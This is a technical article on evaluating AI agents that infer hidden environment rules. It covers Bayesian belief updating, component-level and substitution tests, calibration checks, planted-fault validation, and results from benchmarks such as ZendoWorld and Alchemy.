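# Evaluating agents that infer how their environment works: component tests, learned world models and realism

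## What an inference-based agent is and which parts of it can be tested

An inference-based agent is an AI system that uses hypotheses about its environment to choose actions, and updates those hypotheses as it gets new evidence. A hypothesis is one possible account of how the environment works ("the red key opens the north door") or what state it is in ("this is the fourth floor"). The set of all hypotheses an agent can consider is its hypothesis space. Many agents don't use hypotheses. A thermostat maps a temperature reading directly to an action, and some neural networks that play video games very well also map their inputs directly to actions.

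The idea comes from control engineering and operations research and is much older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it into AI using the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot's wheels overshoot, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of the building but unsure whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. The robot therefore has to remember what it did and what it saw, and sometimes its best move is to go and read a sign on the wall to find out where it is.

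### The loop from observation to action

Suppose an agent is in a room with a closed door and four levers, A, B, C and D. Exactly one lever controls the door, and the agent does not know which. Pulling that lever opens the door with probability 0.8, while pulling any other opens it with probability 0.1 because the latch is faulty. The door shuts after every pull, and the controlling lever never changes. The agent therefore starts with four hypotheses, one per lever, and gives each a probability of 0.25.

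One turn of the loop begins when the agent observes whether the door opened. The agent then updates its belief state, which is the set of probabilities it currently gives to its hypotheses. It raises the probability of hypotheses under which the observation was likely and lowers the probability of the others. The planner, which chooses actions, then compares the available pulls using the world model, which predicts what follows from an action. If the task needs several moves, the world model uses each prediction as the input to the next, producing a sequence of predicted steps called a rollout. The agent carries out the chosen action, and the new observation starts another turn.

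Suppose the agent keeps pulling lever C although B is the right one. It may have misread its camera image and taken a shut door for an open one. It may have seen the door correctly but given too much weight to one lucky opening. Its world model may contain the wrong probabilities, or its planner may never try the pull that would show which lever is right. All these faults can produce the same behavior, which is the practical reason for testing the parts separately.

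"World model" causes the most confusion of the terms in this loop. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its generated frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward) judges one by whether it improves task performance. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for learned models of dynamics, rewards and the distribution of tasks together. For testing, it is more useful to define the world model narrowly, as whatever in the agent predicts the results of an action, whether a person wrote it or a system learned it from data. Chu and colleagues also treat the planner as separate from the world model. Testers have good reason to do the same, because a score that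 combines prediction with the choice of action cannot show which of them failed.

### The decision process in symbols

The standard formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling and colleagues' version has six elements: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a set of observations $\Omega$, and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$ giving the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation $o$ but never the state $s$.

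For the levers, the state is the identity of the controlling lever, the actions are the four pulls, and the observations are "open" and "shut". No pull changes which lever controls the door, so the transition function leaves the state unchanged. The observation function gives "open" a probability of 0.8 when the agent pulls the controlling lever and 0.1 when it pulls another. A fact about how the room works is thus represented as a hidden state, so the same mathematics covers both kinds of hypothesis. The reward is optional. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, leave it out of the environments their agents explore because they want to test what an agent has learned about an environment, not how well it has pursued one goal there.

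Bayes' rule governs the update. For a hypothesis $h$ and an observation $o$,

$$P(h \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(o)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation; $P(o \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true; and $P(h \mid o)$ is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Dividing by $P(o)$ makes the posteriors add up to one. When the state can change between observations, the update from an old belief state $b$ to a new one $b'$ needs a prediction as well:

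$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the action, and the factor $O$ corrects it by what the agent then observed.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example of this with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and the agent stays put if it runs into the end of the row. The agent starts out equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal squares. After it steps east and does not see the goal, its belief state is (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After it steps east again and still does not see the goal, its belief state is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Most of the probability is now on the fourth square because a successful step from the second would have reached the goal.

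A correctly computed belief state contains everything that past actions and observations reveal about the present state. Kaelbling and colleagues accordingly split the agent into a state estimator, which produces the belief state, and a policy, which turns it into an action. This split lets a tester check each part separately, by comparing the estimator's output with the correct probabilities or by giving the policy the correct probabilities and observing which actions it chooses. The whole distribution matters, not just the most likely hypothesis, because an agent that is 40% sure should often look for more information, while one that is 95% sure should act.

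All of this assumes a correct model. When an agent plans over beliefs, it seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this is not a problem when the beliefs are computed from a true model, because they then match the real probabilities. Beliefs computed from a model learned from data may not match them. If the learned model makes some states look better than they are, the planner will steer towards those states.

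Misspecification, where no hypothesis the agent can consider is true, is worse. If a timer opens the door, all four lever hypotheses are false, yet their probabilities still add up to one and nothing in Bayes' rule reveals the error. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) reports an example from a game in which an agent sees pictures of coloured blocks, each marked as obeying or breaking a hidden rule, then builds new scenes to test its ideas and finally guesses the rule. An agent given the game's own rule language solved 95.5% of the games and failed only on the rule that the language could not express.

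### What a tester can read or set in each kind of agent

The loop is easiest to inspect when the agent keeps an explicit list of hypotheses with a probability for each. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) simulates an agent that starts with 81 candidate rules and gathers evidence about them until it selects one on trial 18. A tester can read all 81 probabilities after every trial, set a different prior, or remove the true rule to see how the agent responds.

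Some explicit agents store less. The game-learning system in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) keeps a full distribution over how each class of object moves, but it keeps only the most probable hypothesis about the rules of collisions, so a tester can't read its uncertainty about them. Other agents have an open-ended list of hypotheses. The "Bayesian Agent" in *Playing ZendoWorld* has a language model propose rules in English and keeps a weighted sample of them. A rule that the language model never proposes has no probability, so a tester should check whether the rule was proposed before concluding that the update is at fault.

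A neural latent-dynamics model represents its hypotheses as vectors of numbers. The best-known example is DreamerV3, which was trained on more than 150 tasks (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). At each time step it holds a recurrent state $h$, which summarises the past, and a stochastic state $z$, which encodes the present. The dynamics predictor network forecasts $z$ from $h$ alone, while the encoder network computes $z$ from $h$ and the new image. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) explains that the dynamics predictor supplies the prior over the latent state and the encoder supplies the posterior. Other networks predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image.

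A tester with access to the network can read all of these quantities. The divergence between the two distributions over $z$ measures how far an observation moved the agent's internal state. The tester can also inspect rollouts, such as the 45 frames that the model of Hafner and colleagues predicted from the five preceding images and a list of actions. But no entry of $z$ stands for "lever B", so the tester has to train a separate classifier to find where that information is, and the results then combine the classifier's errors with the agent's. The learned posterior is also not guaranteed to agree with Bayes' rule.

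Setting quantities is harder still. In DreamerV3, the actor, the network that picks actions, learns from imagined rollouts but selects actions in the real environment "without lookahead", from $h$ and $z$ alone. Swapping in a perfect dynamics predictor at test time would therefore not change any actions. To measure how much a better world model would help, the tester must retrain the actor inside it.

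World models written as programs are close to ideal for testing. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write functions for the starting state, transitions, observations and rewards. Their system, Pinductor, runs each candidate program against ten recorded episodes, scores how well the predicted observations match the recorded ones, and returns the score and the worst mismatches to the language model for revision. While acting, the agent represents its belief state as particles, which are weighted samples of states. A tester can read every line, call the transition function on any state and action, overwrite the particles, or replace any one function with the true one.

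*PoE-World* (2025) assembles its world model from many small programs, which lets it handle chance and hidden state but leaves a tester ten times as much code to read as earlier systems of the kind. *Schema* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and stores what the agent learns as revisions to a program, so a tester can replay them and look for the one that introduced an error. The main weakness is that the same request can produce different programs. When Six and colleagues sent an identical request to the language model fifty times, it returned an exactly correct model of a block-stacking world in 36% of cases. Testing one such program therefore covers only one of the programs that the request could have produced.

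The remaining agents are language models whose hypotheses appear only in text, or are not written down at all. For example, the "Direct LLM" baseline of Six and colleagues chooses actions directly from the record of past observations and actions. The tester can read the model's output and whatever is stored by the harness, the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The tester can also ask the model for probabilities, but it may not act on the ones it reports. To set a belief, the tester has to write a statement such as "lever B controls the door" into the prompt, and the model may not adopt it. Only further tests of its behaviour can settle whether such a system has a world model at all.

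Readable hypotheses reliably make an agent's faults easier to see, but they only sometimes improve its score. *Playing ZendoWorld* reports that a plain prompted agent won 44.5% of games and the Bayesian Agent 13.6%, with both using the same small model (GPT-5 mini). However, when agents could see only part of the grid, the Direct LLM baseline fell to near zero on three of five grid-world tasks, and Pinductor did far better on those three.

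### Three levels of test

A unit-level test checks whether one component does its own job correctly, using controlled inputs and a known right output. For the levers, the tester feeds the agent a fixed series of pulls and outcomes, then compares the agent's probabilities with those of an ideal observer, a reference agent that updates exactly by Bayes' rule from the true prior. To do this, the tester must know the ground truth, meaning the actual rules and state of the test environment, which the agent doesn't have.

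A substitution test replaces one component's output with the correct output and measures how the whole agent's score changes. Here the tester tells the planner that B is the controlling lever and measures how much more often the door opens. The change shows how much that component's errors were lowering the agent's score in this task. A component can be badly wrong without lowering the score if the planner would have made the same choice anyway.

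An end-to-end test runs the complete agent unmodified and scores only what it achieves, such as how many times the door opens in twenty pulls. It is the only level of testing possible for every kind of agent, and the closest to what a user cares about. However, it does not show which part of the agent is at fault, and Warrier and colleagues warn that a high score may come from a memorised way of acting rather than any general understanding of the environment.

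Six and colleagues ran something like all three. In the grid worlds, the probability that the belief state gave to the true hidden state rose as an episode went on. In the block-stacking world, Pinductor won 60% of episodes end to end. When they put hand-written true models into the same belief-updating and planning code, the agent won 97%. These figures are coarse because they come from ten random seeds of three episodes each, but the gap is large enough to attribute most of the lost wins to the learned model. By inspection, they then traced the error to a single convention, how the gripper behaves at the edge of the row, which the recorded episodes had not settled.

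Scores at different levels can rank agents differently. The Bayesian Agent won 13.6% of its ZendoWorld games, yet it was the best of all the players at predicting whether a scene would obey the hidden rule, with 75.2% correct. Human players predicted 53.9% correctly and won 73.3% of the games they played, a subset of six. *Playing ZendoWorld* takes this as evidence that a player can label examples well without finding the rule, which seems right. But prediction accuracy also depends on which scenes are labelled, and the players chose their own. A scene is most informative when the remaining hypotheses split evenly over its label, and on such a scene even a perfect reasoner is right only half the time. In runs where the Bayesian Agent received exact descriptions instead of pictures, its scenes carried almost no expected information after about ten examples. Some of its accuracy may therefore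 come from choosing scenes whose labels it could already predict. A unit-level test avoids this by giving every agent the same inputs.

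## Testing the inference step in a world whose rules are known

In a unit-level test of inference, the tester pulls the levers and the agent only watches. If agents pulled the levers themselves, a good explorer would collect better evidence than a poor one, and their final beliefs would differ even if both updated perfectly. The test leaves out vision and planning for the same reason, so it measures only how well the agent turns evidence into probabilities.

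### Setting up the test

The tester first lists every hypothesis in a small hypothesis space and assigns a prior to each. The lever room has four hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.25. The agent needs this information and the door's opening probabilities (0.8 and 0.1). If the agent had to estimate the 0.8 itself, the test would no longer isolate the inference step, because a wrong posterior could come from a wrong likelihood.

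Next, the tester draws the true hypothesis at random from that prior. Choosing it by hand spoils the test, because the prior given to the agent is then false. If B is always the true lever, for example, an agent that tends to favour B will look better than one that updates correctly. The tester then simulates a fixed series of pulls under the true hypothesis and gives the agent the results as symbols, such as "A: shut", so it can't misperceive them.

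The last step is to read the agent's belief state. An agent with explicit probabilities only has to print them. With a language model, the tester can read the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, as *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) does. This avoids the noise of estimating them from many sampled replies and suits the lever room, where each answer is a single letter, but the tester needs access to those probabilities. Alternatively, the tester can ask the model to state its probabilities. That works with any model, but software then has to extract the numbers from the reply, and the extraction can fail without anyone noticing.

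One agent in *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) was a language model that had to work out which of two doors hid a tiger while keeping a running summary of its belief in English. Software extracted the percentages from the summary and recorded fifty-fifty when it could not. The agent's average Brier score (the squared error of its probabilities, added up over both doors) was 0.500, and its average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.693. A constant fifty-fifty belief gives exactly those values, so we can't tell from them whether the model was really undecided or the software failed to read its summaries. A tester should count unreadable answers separately and check that the stated probabilities add up to one before rescaling them.

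### Comparing the agent's beliefs with the exact posterior

Suppose the tester pulls A and the door stays shut, then pulls B and it opens. Multiplying each prior by the two likelihoods and dividing by the total, 0.23, gives the exact posterior:

| Controlling lever | Prior | Chance of "A: shut" | Chance of "B: open" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.022 |
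| B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1800 | 0.783 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0225 | 0.098 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0225 | 0.098 |

These are the ideal observer's beliefs. Enumeration is easy here, but designers have also built ideal observers for more complex worlds, such as Alchemy, a game with hidden chemical rules.

Suppose an agent reports 0.99 for B and divides the rest equally among the other levers. It passes a test of its top answer, since B is the most probable lever, but fails a test of its probabilities. The correct odds on B are 3.6 to 1. Each further opening by B would multiply them by eight, to 29 to 1 and then 230 to 1, so the agent would need to see two more openings to justify odds of 99 to 1. The error also affects behaviour, because a planner that stops exploring at a probability of 0.95 would stop now, when it should see B work at least once more.

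To put a number on the error, testers often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the exact posterior $p$ and the reported belief $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_h p(h)\,\ln\frac{p(h)}{q(h)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the agent's probabilities match the correct ones. The overconfident agent scores 0.52, not much better than the 0.66 of an agent that ignored both pulls and still reports 0.25 for every lever. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, separates them more clearly, giving 0.21 for the overconfident agent and 0.53 for the one that ignored the evidence. The gap is smaller under KL divergence because it heavily penalises an agent for nearly ruling out something that could well be true. If the agent reports exactly zero for such a hypothesis, the divergence is infinite, so a single zero makes the average over a thousand cases infinite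 too. The tester should decide beforehand how to treat zeros, for example by replacing them with 0.001, and should report both measures.

Comparing an agent's answer with the exact posterior removes luck from the score. Suppose C is the controlling lever and B opened the door by chance, as it would on 10% of pulls. The exact updater then gives C a probability of only 0.098, while the agent that ignored the evidence gives it 0.25 and looks better when scored on the probability given to the true lever. Measured against the exact posterior, the first agent has no error and the second has a large one, and a single case is enough to show this.

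### Hypotheses that no evidence can separate

In the table, C and D have the same likelihoods in both columns. This will remain true as long as the tester pulls only A and B, so no amount of evidence can tell an agent which of the two controls the door. The two hypotheses are not identifiable, meaning that they predict the same observations under every action available in the test. If the truth is D, an agent that names D has only guessed better than one that names C. The test should therefore treat C and D as one equivalence class and compare the agent's total for the class with the correct total, 0.196. If the tester can also pull C, the class splits, because equivalence depends on the available actions as well as the hypotheses.

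Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) generalise this idea in *AI in a vat*. They ask how much a simulated world for testing AI agents can leave out without the agent being able to tell. They answer that a world matters to an agent only through its "interface": the actions the agent can take, the outcomes it can receive, and the probability of each sequence of outcomes given a sequence of actions. Many world models can generate the same interface, and an agent inside the simulation cannot distinguish between them, however capable it is.

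Bisimulation is one way to find redundant states. It merges two states if every action gives the same outcome probabilities from both, and the same probability of moving into each merged group. A tester who checks only the outcome probabilities will merge states that behave differently later. For example, if the door works normally under two hypotheses but under one of them the latch jams after the fifth pull, the observations don't differ until the sixth pull.

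Merging states does not always produce the smallest possible model, and Rosas and colleagues show that two models of the same interface can reduce to different final models. But if the models' states contain only information from the past, as belief states do, they always reduce to the same minimal model, apart from the labels on its states. Each state of this minimal model groups all the histories after which future outcomes have the same probabilities under every possible series of actions.

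This means that two agents can describe the world in different terms and still have to agree on their predictions, so a tester can fairly score an agent on its predictions without being able to read its hypotheses. In the lever room, the chance that the door opens when the agent pulls a lever is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the probability that this lever controls the door. After the two observations, the right predictions are 0.648 for B, 0.168 for C or D and 0.115 for A. The overconfident agent would predict 0.793 for B. A tester can invert the formula to recover the agent's beliefs from its predictions, without naming a hypothesis to it. However, a wrong prediction may come from a wrong world model even when the update was right.

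A tester can also check the relative probability of C and D. Pulls of A and B provide no evidence about it, so if the prior gave C 0.4 and D 0.1, the ratio should stay at four to one. If the ratio changes, the agent has updated without evidence. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove a theorem that looks stronger, in which indistinguishable states have equal probability after one step whatever the prior was. However, their definition of indistinguishable also requires the environment to move into both states with equal probability. A hidden rule that never changes does not meet that condition, so a tester who applied the theorem to the lever room would mark a correct agent wrong.

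Agents can also be tested on equivalent histories, which support the same beliefs. In the lever room, "A: shut" followed by "B: open" is equivalent to the reverse order, so an agent that answers differently for the two orders has made an error, and the tester can see this without computing any posterior. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested for the same inconsistency in actions, using 24 pairs of histories from a simulated network attack. The two histories in each pair had the same exact posterior, and the difference between the agent's choices was measured on a scale from 0 to 0.693. The model that kept its beliefs in English had a median of 0.043, but a quarter of its pairs were at or near the maximum. A model that received exact probabilities had a median of zero and an upper quartile of 0.229, although some of that is noise because there were only five samples per history. The most consistent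 agent saw only the latest observation and held no beliefs, so consistency is weak evidence of good inference unless the agent also gets the probabilities right.

### Calibration, when the exact posterior is out of reach

If the hypotheses are programs or long descriptions, the tester cannot enumerate them and so has no exact posterior. But the tester drew the true hypothesis in every case, and so can still test whether the agent is calibrated. An agent is calibrated if the things it believes with probability 0.8 are true 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

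Suppose an agent reports 0.8 in 200 separate cases and is right in 150 of them, or 75%. If the agent is calibrated, the standard error of that percentage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.028$$

The gap of 0.05 is therefore 1.8 standard errors. A calibrated agent would be at least this far off about 8% of the time, so the result does not yet show a fault. With 800 cases, the same 75% would be 3.5 standard errors off, which would show a fault. The tester needs roughly 530 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 75%.

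Two mistakes make such results look stronger than they are. Testers usually sort reports into bins (around 0.1, around 0.2 and so on), and the first mistake is to ignore how many bins there are. With ten bins, a calibrated agent has a better than even chance of being off by at least 1.8 standard errors in one or more of them. The second mistake is to treat reports from the same episode as independent. One misleading observation early in an episode can affect every later report in it, so ten episodes of twenty steps each don't provide two hundred independent cases.

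A more basic problem is that an agent can be perfectly calibrated without learning anything. An agent that reports 0.25 for every lever, whatever it has seen, is right a quarter of the time, which matches its reports.

Statisticians developed a more thorough version of this test, called simulation-based calibration, to check their own software. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gave the method its standard form. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, gives the data to the updater and takes, say, 100 samples from the resulting posterior. The tester then counts how many samples are lower than the true value. If the updater is exact, the true value is distributed like one more sample from that posterior, so every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

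Over many runs, a histogram of the counts should be flat. If it isn't, its shape suggests what is wrong. A U shape means the truth lies at or beyond the edge of the samples too often, so the posteriors are too narrow and the updater is overconfident. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and a slope means they are shifted to one side.

Talts and colleagues describe two forerunners of this idea. Geweke's 2004 method alternates between sampling from the posterior and simulating new data, in one long chain that can take a long time to converge. In 2006, Cook, Gelman and Rubin used the true value's position within the posterior, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. With a finite number of samples, that fraction can take only certain values, and the method indicated serious faults when Talts and colleagues tried it on a simple regression that their software was known to handle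 correctly. Counting ranks solves this problem if the samples are independent. Correlated samples produce spikes at both ends of the histogram, which look much like overconfidence.

The procedure takes a lot of computation because each simulated case requires a full run of the updater. Talts and colleagues found that about twenty cases per bar was a good compromise, so even a histogram with ten bars needs about 200 runs. They used 10,000 runs for most of their examples.

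Like ordinary calibration, the original form also fails to catch an updater that ignores the data and returns the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that the check can detect this fault if the quantity being ranked depends on the data as well as the hypothesis. Many statisticians had believed that no check of this kind could. They especially recommend ranking the likelihood of the data. They also break ties at random, which makes the method work for discrete hypotheses such as levers.

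In the lever room, the choice of comparison determines whether the test can detect an agent that ignores the evidence. Suppose the tester pulls A and B once each, draws one lever at random according to the agent's belief state, and compares it with the true lever. If the tester ranks the two levers alphabetically, with a coin toss for ties, the true lever ranks higher in half of all runs, both for an exact updater and for an agent that ignores the evidence and always reports 0.25. If the tester instead ranks them by how probable each lever made the observed results, the figure is still 50% for the exact updater but 72% for the agent that ignores the evidence. With a hundred runs, 72% is more than four standard errors from 50%.

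Modrák and colleagues point out that a failure shows a mismatch between the simulator, the agent's model and its method of computing the posterior, but not where the mismatch lies. The test also cannot detect whether the agent's model is misspecified for the real world, because all of the test data come from the tester's own simulator.

### Planting faults to check the test

If an agent passes, either its inference is sound or the test cannot detect what is wrong with it. To find out which faults a test can detect, the tester plants them one at a time in a correct updater and runs the test on the result. The obvious candidates follow from the update equation: a wrong prior, a missing observation step (the agent never corrects its belief by what it sees) and a missing prediction step (the agent never allows for the state changing). Counting every piece of evidence twice is another good one,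 because it imitates overconfidence. After "A: shut" and "B: open", the faulty updaters would report:

| Updater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.022 | 0.783 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Wrong prior (0.7 for A, 0.1 for each other lever) | 0.135 | 0.692 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| No observation step | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| No prediction step | 0.022 | 0.783 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Evidence counted twice | 0.001 | 0.969 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

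All the updaters except the one with no observation step give the right top answer, so a test that checks only the top answer would miss most of these faults. A longer run also helps tell the faults apart. With the wrong prior, the odds of A against B are seven times too high both before the first pull and after the hundredth, while counting evidence twice makes the error in the odds grow as evidence accumulates.

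The updater with no prediction step gets everything right, because the controlling lever never changes and there is nothing to predict. To expose the fault, the tester has to let the controlling lever change. Suppose that between pulls there is a one in five chance that the controlling lever is redrawn at random from all four. The same two observations still barely reveal the fault, because the correct probability for B becomes 0.773 and the faulty updater still gives 0.783. But if the tester pulls B six times, and the door opens the first five times and stays shut on the sixth, the correct probability for B is 0.52, while the faulty updater gives 0.9996.

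Chattopadhayay and Halder's experiments of September 2026 ran into this difficulty. Their Belief-State Engine is an exact Bayesian updater that runs outside a language model (GPT-4o) and shows the model only the current probabilities, not the record of what happened. In the tiger game, listening loses the agent 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door earns 10 points, or loses 100 if the tiger is behind it. The intact system found the right door in 21 of 25 episodes.

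With the observation step removed, the system found the right door in only one of 25 episodes. Its belief never moved from fifty-fifty, and in 23 episodes it was still listening when time ran out. Removing the prediction step did no visible harm, with 23 successes out of 25. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes almost nothing in this game. In a separate run, the intact system also fell two short of a perfect score, with 38 successes out of 40, so a difference of two successes means little.

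The paper predicted that removing the prediction step would cause "severe degradation" in its second environment, a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, which the agent scans and attacks. The agent did only slightly worse, breaking into 44.0% of the network without the step and 47.3% with it. The paper explains that the environment was unfinished and that its transition function left the state unchanged whatever the agent did. The step therefore did nothing in this environment, and the predicted degradation remains untested.

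Their list also included the wrong prior, but they never ran that experiment. Their abstract mentions ten such experiments, of which they ran three, and the third changed the language model's sampling temperature. In statistics, Talts and colleagues did test a wrong prior. They drew true values from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and gave the updater one with a standard deviation of 1, and the histogram showed a clear U shape.

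The missing prediction step was a realistic fault to choose, because an earlier published version of the engine had left it out by mistake. Neither experiment would have caught the error. Chattopadhayay and Halder say they cut the programme short because the full version needed around 100,000 paid calls to a language model, but checking for this error needs none. A tester can run the faulty and correct updaters on the same fixed sequence of actions and observations, in a world that changes, and compare their probabilities directly.

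### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Language models that do their own updating can also be compared with an exact posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models a set of hypotheses, the priors and the results of experiments in one conversation, and asked for the posterior. The KL divergence from the exact answer became large after only a few experiments. When the models could reason at length before answering, the divergence fell sharply for all three models tested, and the models did better on the task that depended on these beliefs. With this reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it stayed mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for up to ten experiments.

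The models wrote down the likelihoods and Bayes' rule correctly but made mistakes in the arithmetic. A tester can check whether arithmetic is the source of the errors by posing the same problem twice, once with likelihoods such as 0.5 and 0.25 and once with likelihoods such as 0.83 and 0.17. If the errors largely disappear with the easy numbers, the model can set up the update correctly but needs a calculator to compute it.

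*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports less favourable results from a game in which models weigh evidence for the prosecution and the defence. The beliefs of large models correlated moderately with the Bayesian posteriors, and those of small models more weakly. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the deviations. This is weaker evidence about inference, however, because the reference posteriors assumed that the pieces of evidence were independent, which was only roughly true. Some of the deviation may therefore come from errors in the reference posteriors.

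Correlation also fails to detect changes of belief that are too large or too small by a constant factor. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a "Bayesian Coherence Coefficient", the correlation between a model's changes of belief and the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes. If these changes are measured in log-odds, an updater that counts all evidence twice doubles every change, so it would score a perfect 1 while reporting 0.969 for lever B instead of 0.783. A tester should also report the slope of the model's changes against the prescribed ones, which would be 2 in this case and 1 for a correct updater.

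*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that in the early rounds of a game, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs they stated in words. A tester who only asks for stated probabilities may therefore mistake a reporting error for an inference error. A tester who cares about behaviour also has to find out which beliefs guide the model's actions before deciding which to score.

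If arithmetic is the main weakness, one remedy is to compute the update with exact code, as the Belief-State Engine does. This seems to help in the tiger game, where opening a door loses 6.5 points on average after a single hint that is 85% reliable, but gains 6.7 after two hints that agree. The language model that kept its beliefs in English opened a door at once in every episode and was right in 32 of 40, while the model that received exact probabilities usually listened first and was right in 38 of 40. The difference in accuracy is suggestive but could still be due to chance (p = 0.09 on an exact test that ignores the pairing of episodes).

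In the network game, the exact updater and the agent that kept its beliefs in English had average scores too close to separate. The exact updater had the worse Brier score, 0.908 against 0.779, but each agent had chosen its own scans, so their beliefs were based on different evidence. The figures cannot mean that the English summaries were the better inference, because no method can beat the exact posterior on average when given the same evidence.

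## Giving the agent the right hypothesis or simpler observations to find the faulty part

The Belief-State Engine moves a language model's belief updates into code that computes them exactly. This can diagnose an agent as well as repair it. If the score rises once the beliefs are correct, the agent's own updating was lowering the score. Substitution tests apply the same idea to each part of the agent. They supply one correct answer at a time and keep the task and scoring the same.

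### What to supply and what to compare the score with

The loop from observation to action has four natural places to supply a right answer. In the lever room, where one of four levers controls the door, they are:

| Aid | What the agent receives | What it must still do | Highest score to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct observations | "B: open" instead of a camera image | Update, predict, plan | Ideal observer's |
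| Correct belief state | Probabilities of 0.022, 0.783, 0.098 and 0.098 | Predict, plan | Ideal observer's |
| True hypothesis | "B controls the door" | Predict, plan | That of an agent told the answer |
| True dynamics | The exact chance of an opening for each pull under each hypothesis | Observe, update, plan | Ideal observer's |

The ideal observer here also chooses its pulls optimally. The correct belief state depends on the agent's own pulls and their results, so the tester runs an exact updater alongside the agent. The updater recomputes the probabilities after each pull, and the tester passes them to the agent before its next choice.

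If correct observations greatly improve the agent's performance, the agent was misperceiving. If they don't help but the correct belief state does, the fault is probably in how the agent updates its beliefs or remembers what happened. An agent that does badly even with the true hypothesis has a poor world model or a poor planner. Supplying the true dynamics as well separates the two, because if the agent still fails when every prediction is right, its planner is faulty.

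The last column of the table matters because the true hypothesis is more than any agent could work out. With only two pulls, an agent that knows B is the right lever pulls it twice and opens the door 1.6 times on average. An ideal observer has to guess first, and its guess opens the door with probability 0.275. It should then pull the same lever again if the door opened and try another if it didn't. This strategy opens the door 0.67 times on average, not much more than the 0.55 from pulling at random. A tester who gave this perfect reasoner the answer would see its score more than double and might conclude that its inference was broken. Supplying the correct belief state avoids this mistake because it would not change the agent's score.

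### Alchemy

In 2021, DeepMind ran a detailed series of substitution tests on a video game it had built to test reinforcement-learning agents. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent could learn the hidden rules of each new game while playing it. The agents are now five years old and are a poor guide to current systems, but the method can still be used.

The player faces a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's size, colour or shape, along with its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player earns that value by dropping the stone into the cauldron. A trial lasts one minute, and an episode has ten trials. The rules linking potions to stones, which Wang and colleagues call the "chemistry", stay the same throughout an episode and change for the next one.

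In every chemistry, the eight possible stone appearances correspond to the corners of a cube, and each colour of potion moves stones along parallel edges in one direction. The colours come in opposite pairs, so green always undoes what red does. Some edges may be missing, in which case a potion has no effect on certain stones. There are 109 possible sets of edges, 48 ways to assign the potion colours to directions, and 32 ways to match stone appearances to corners, which makes 167,424 possible chemistries. A player that knows the structure they share can rule out most of them after a few experiments.

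The game has a 3D version and a symbolic version with the same chemistries. In the 3D version, the agent sees a 96 by 72 pixel image and has to steer a hand, over 1,800 frames per trial. In the symbolic version, it receives a list of the stones' and potions' features, and one action puts a chosen stone into a chosen potion or the cauldron, with 20 actions per trial. The symbolic version therefore supplies correct observations and also removes the need to steer a hand.

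Wang and colleagues wrote three reference agents. The random heuristic dips a stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15, then drops it in the cauldron and starts on another. The ideal observer keeps a belief state over all the chemistries and searches every sequence of actions to the end of the current trial. The oracle does a similar search but is given the chemistry from the start. The main trained agent was a transformer network with a memory, named V-MPO after its training algorithm.

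| Player | Mean score per episode |
|---|---|
| V-MPO agent, 3D version | 156.2 |
| V-MPO agent, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

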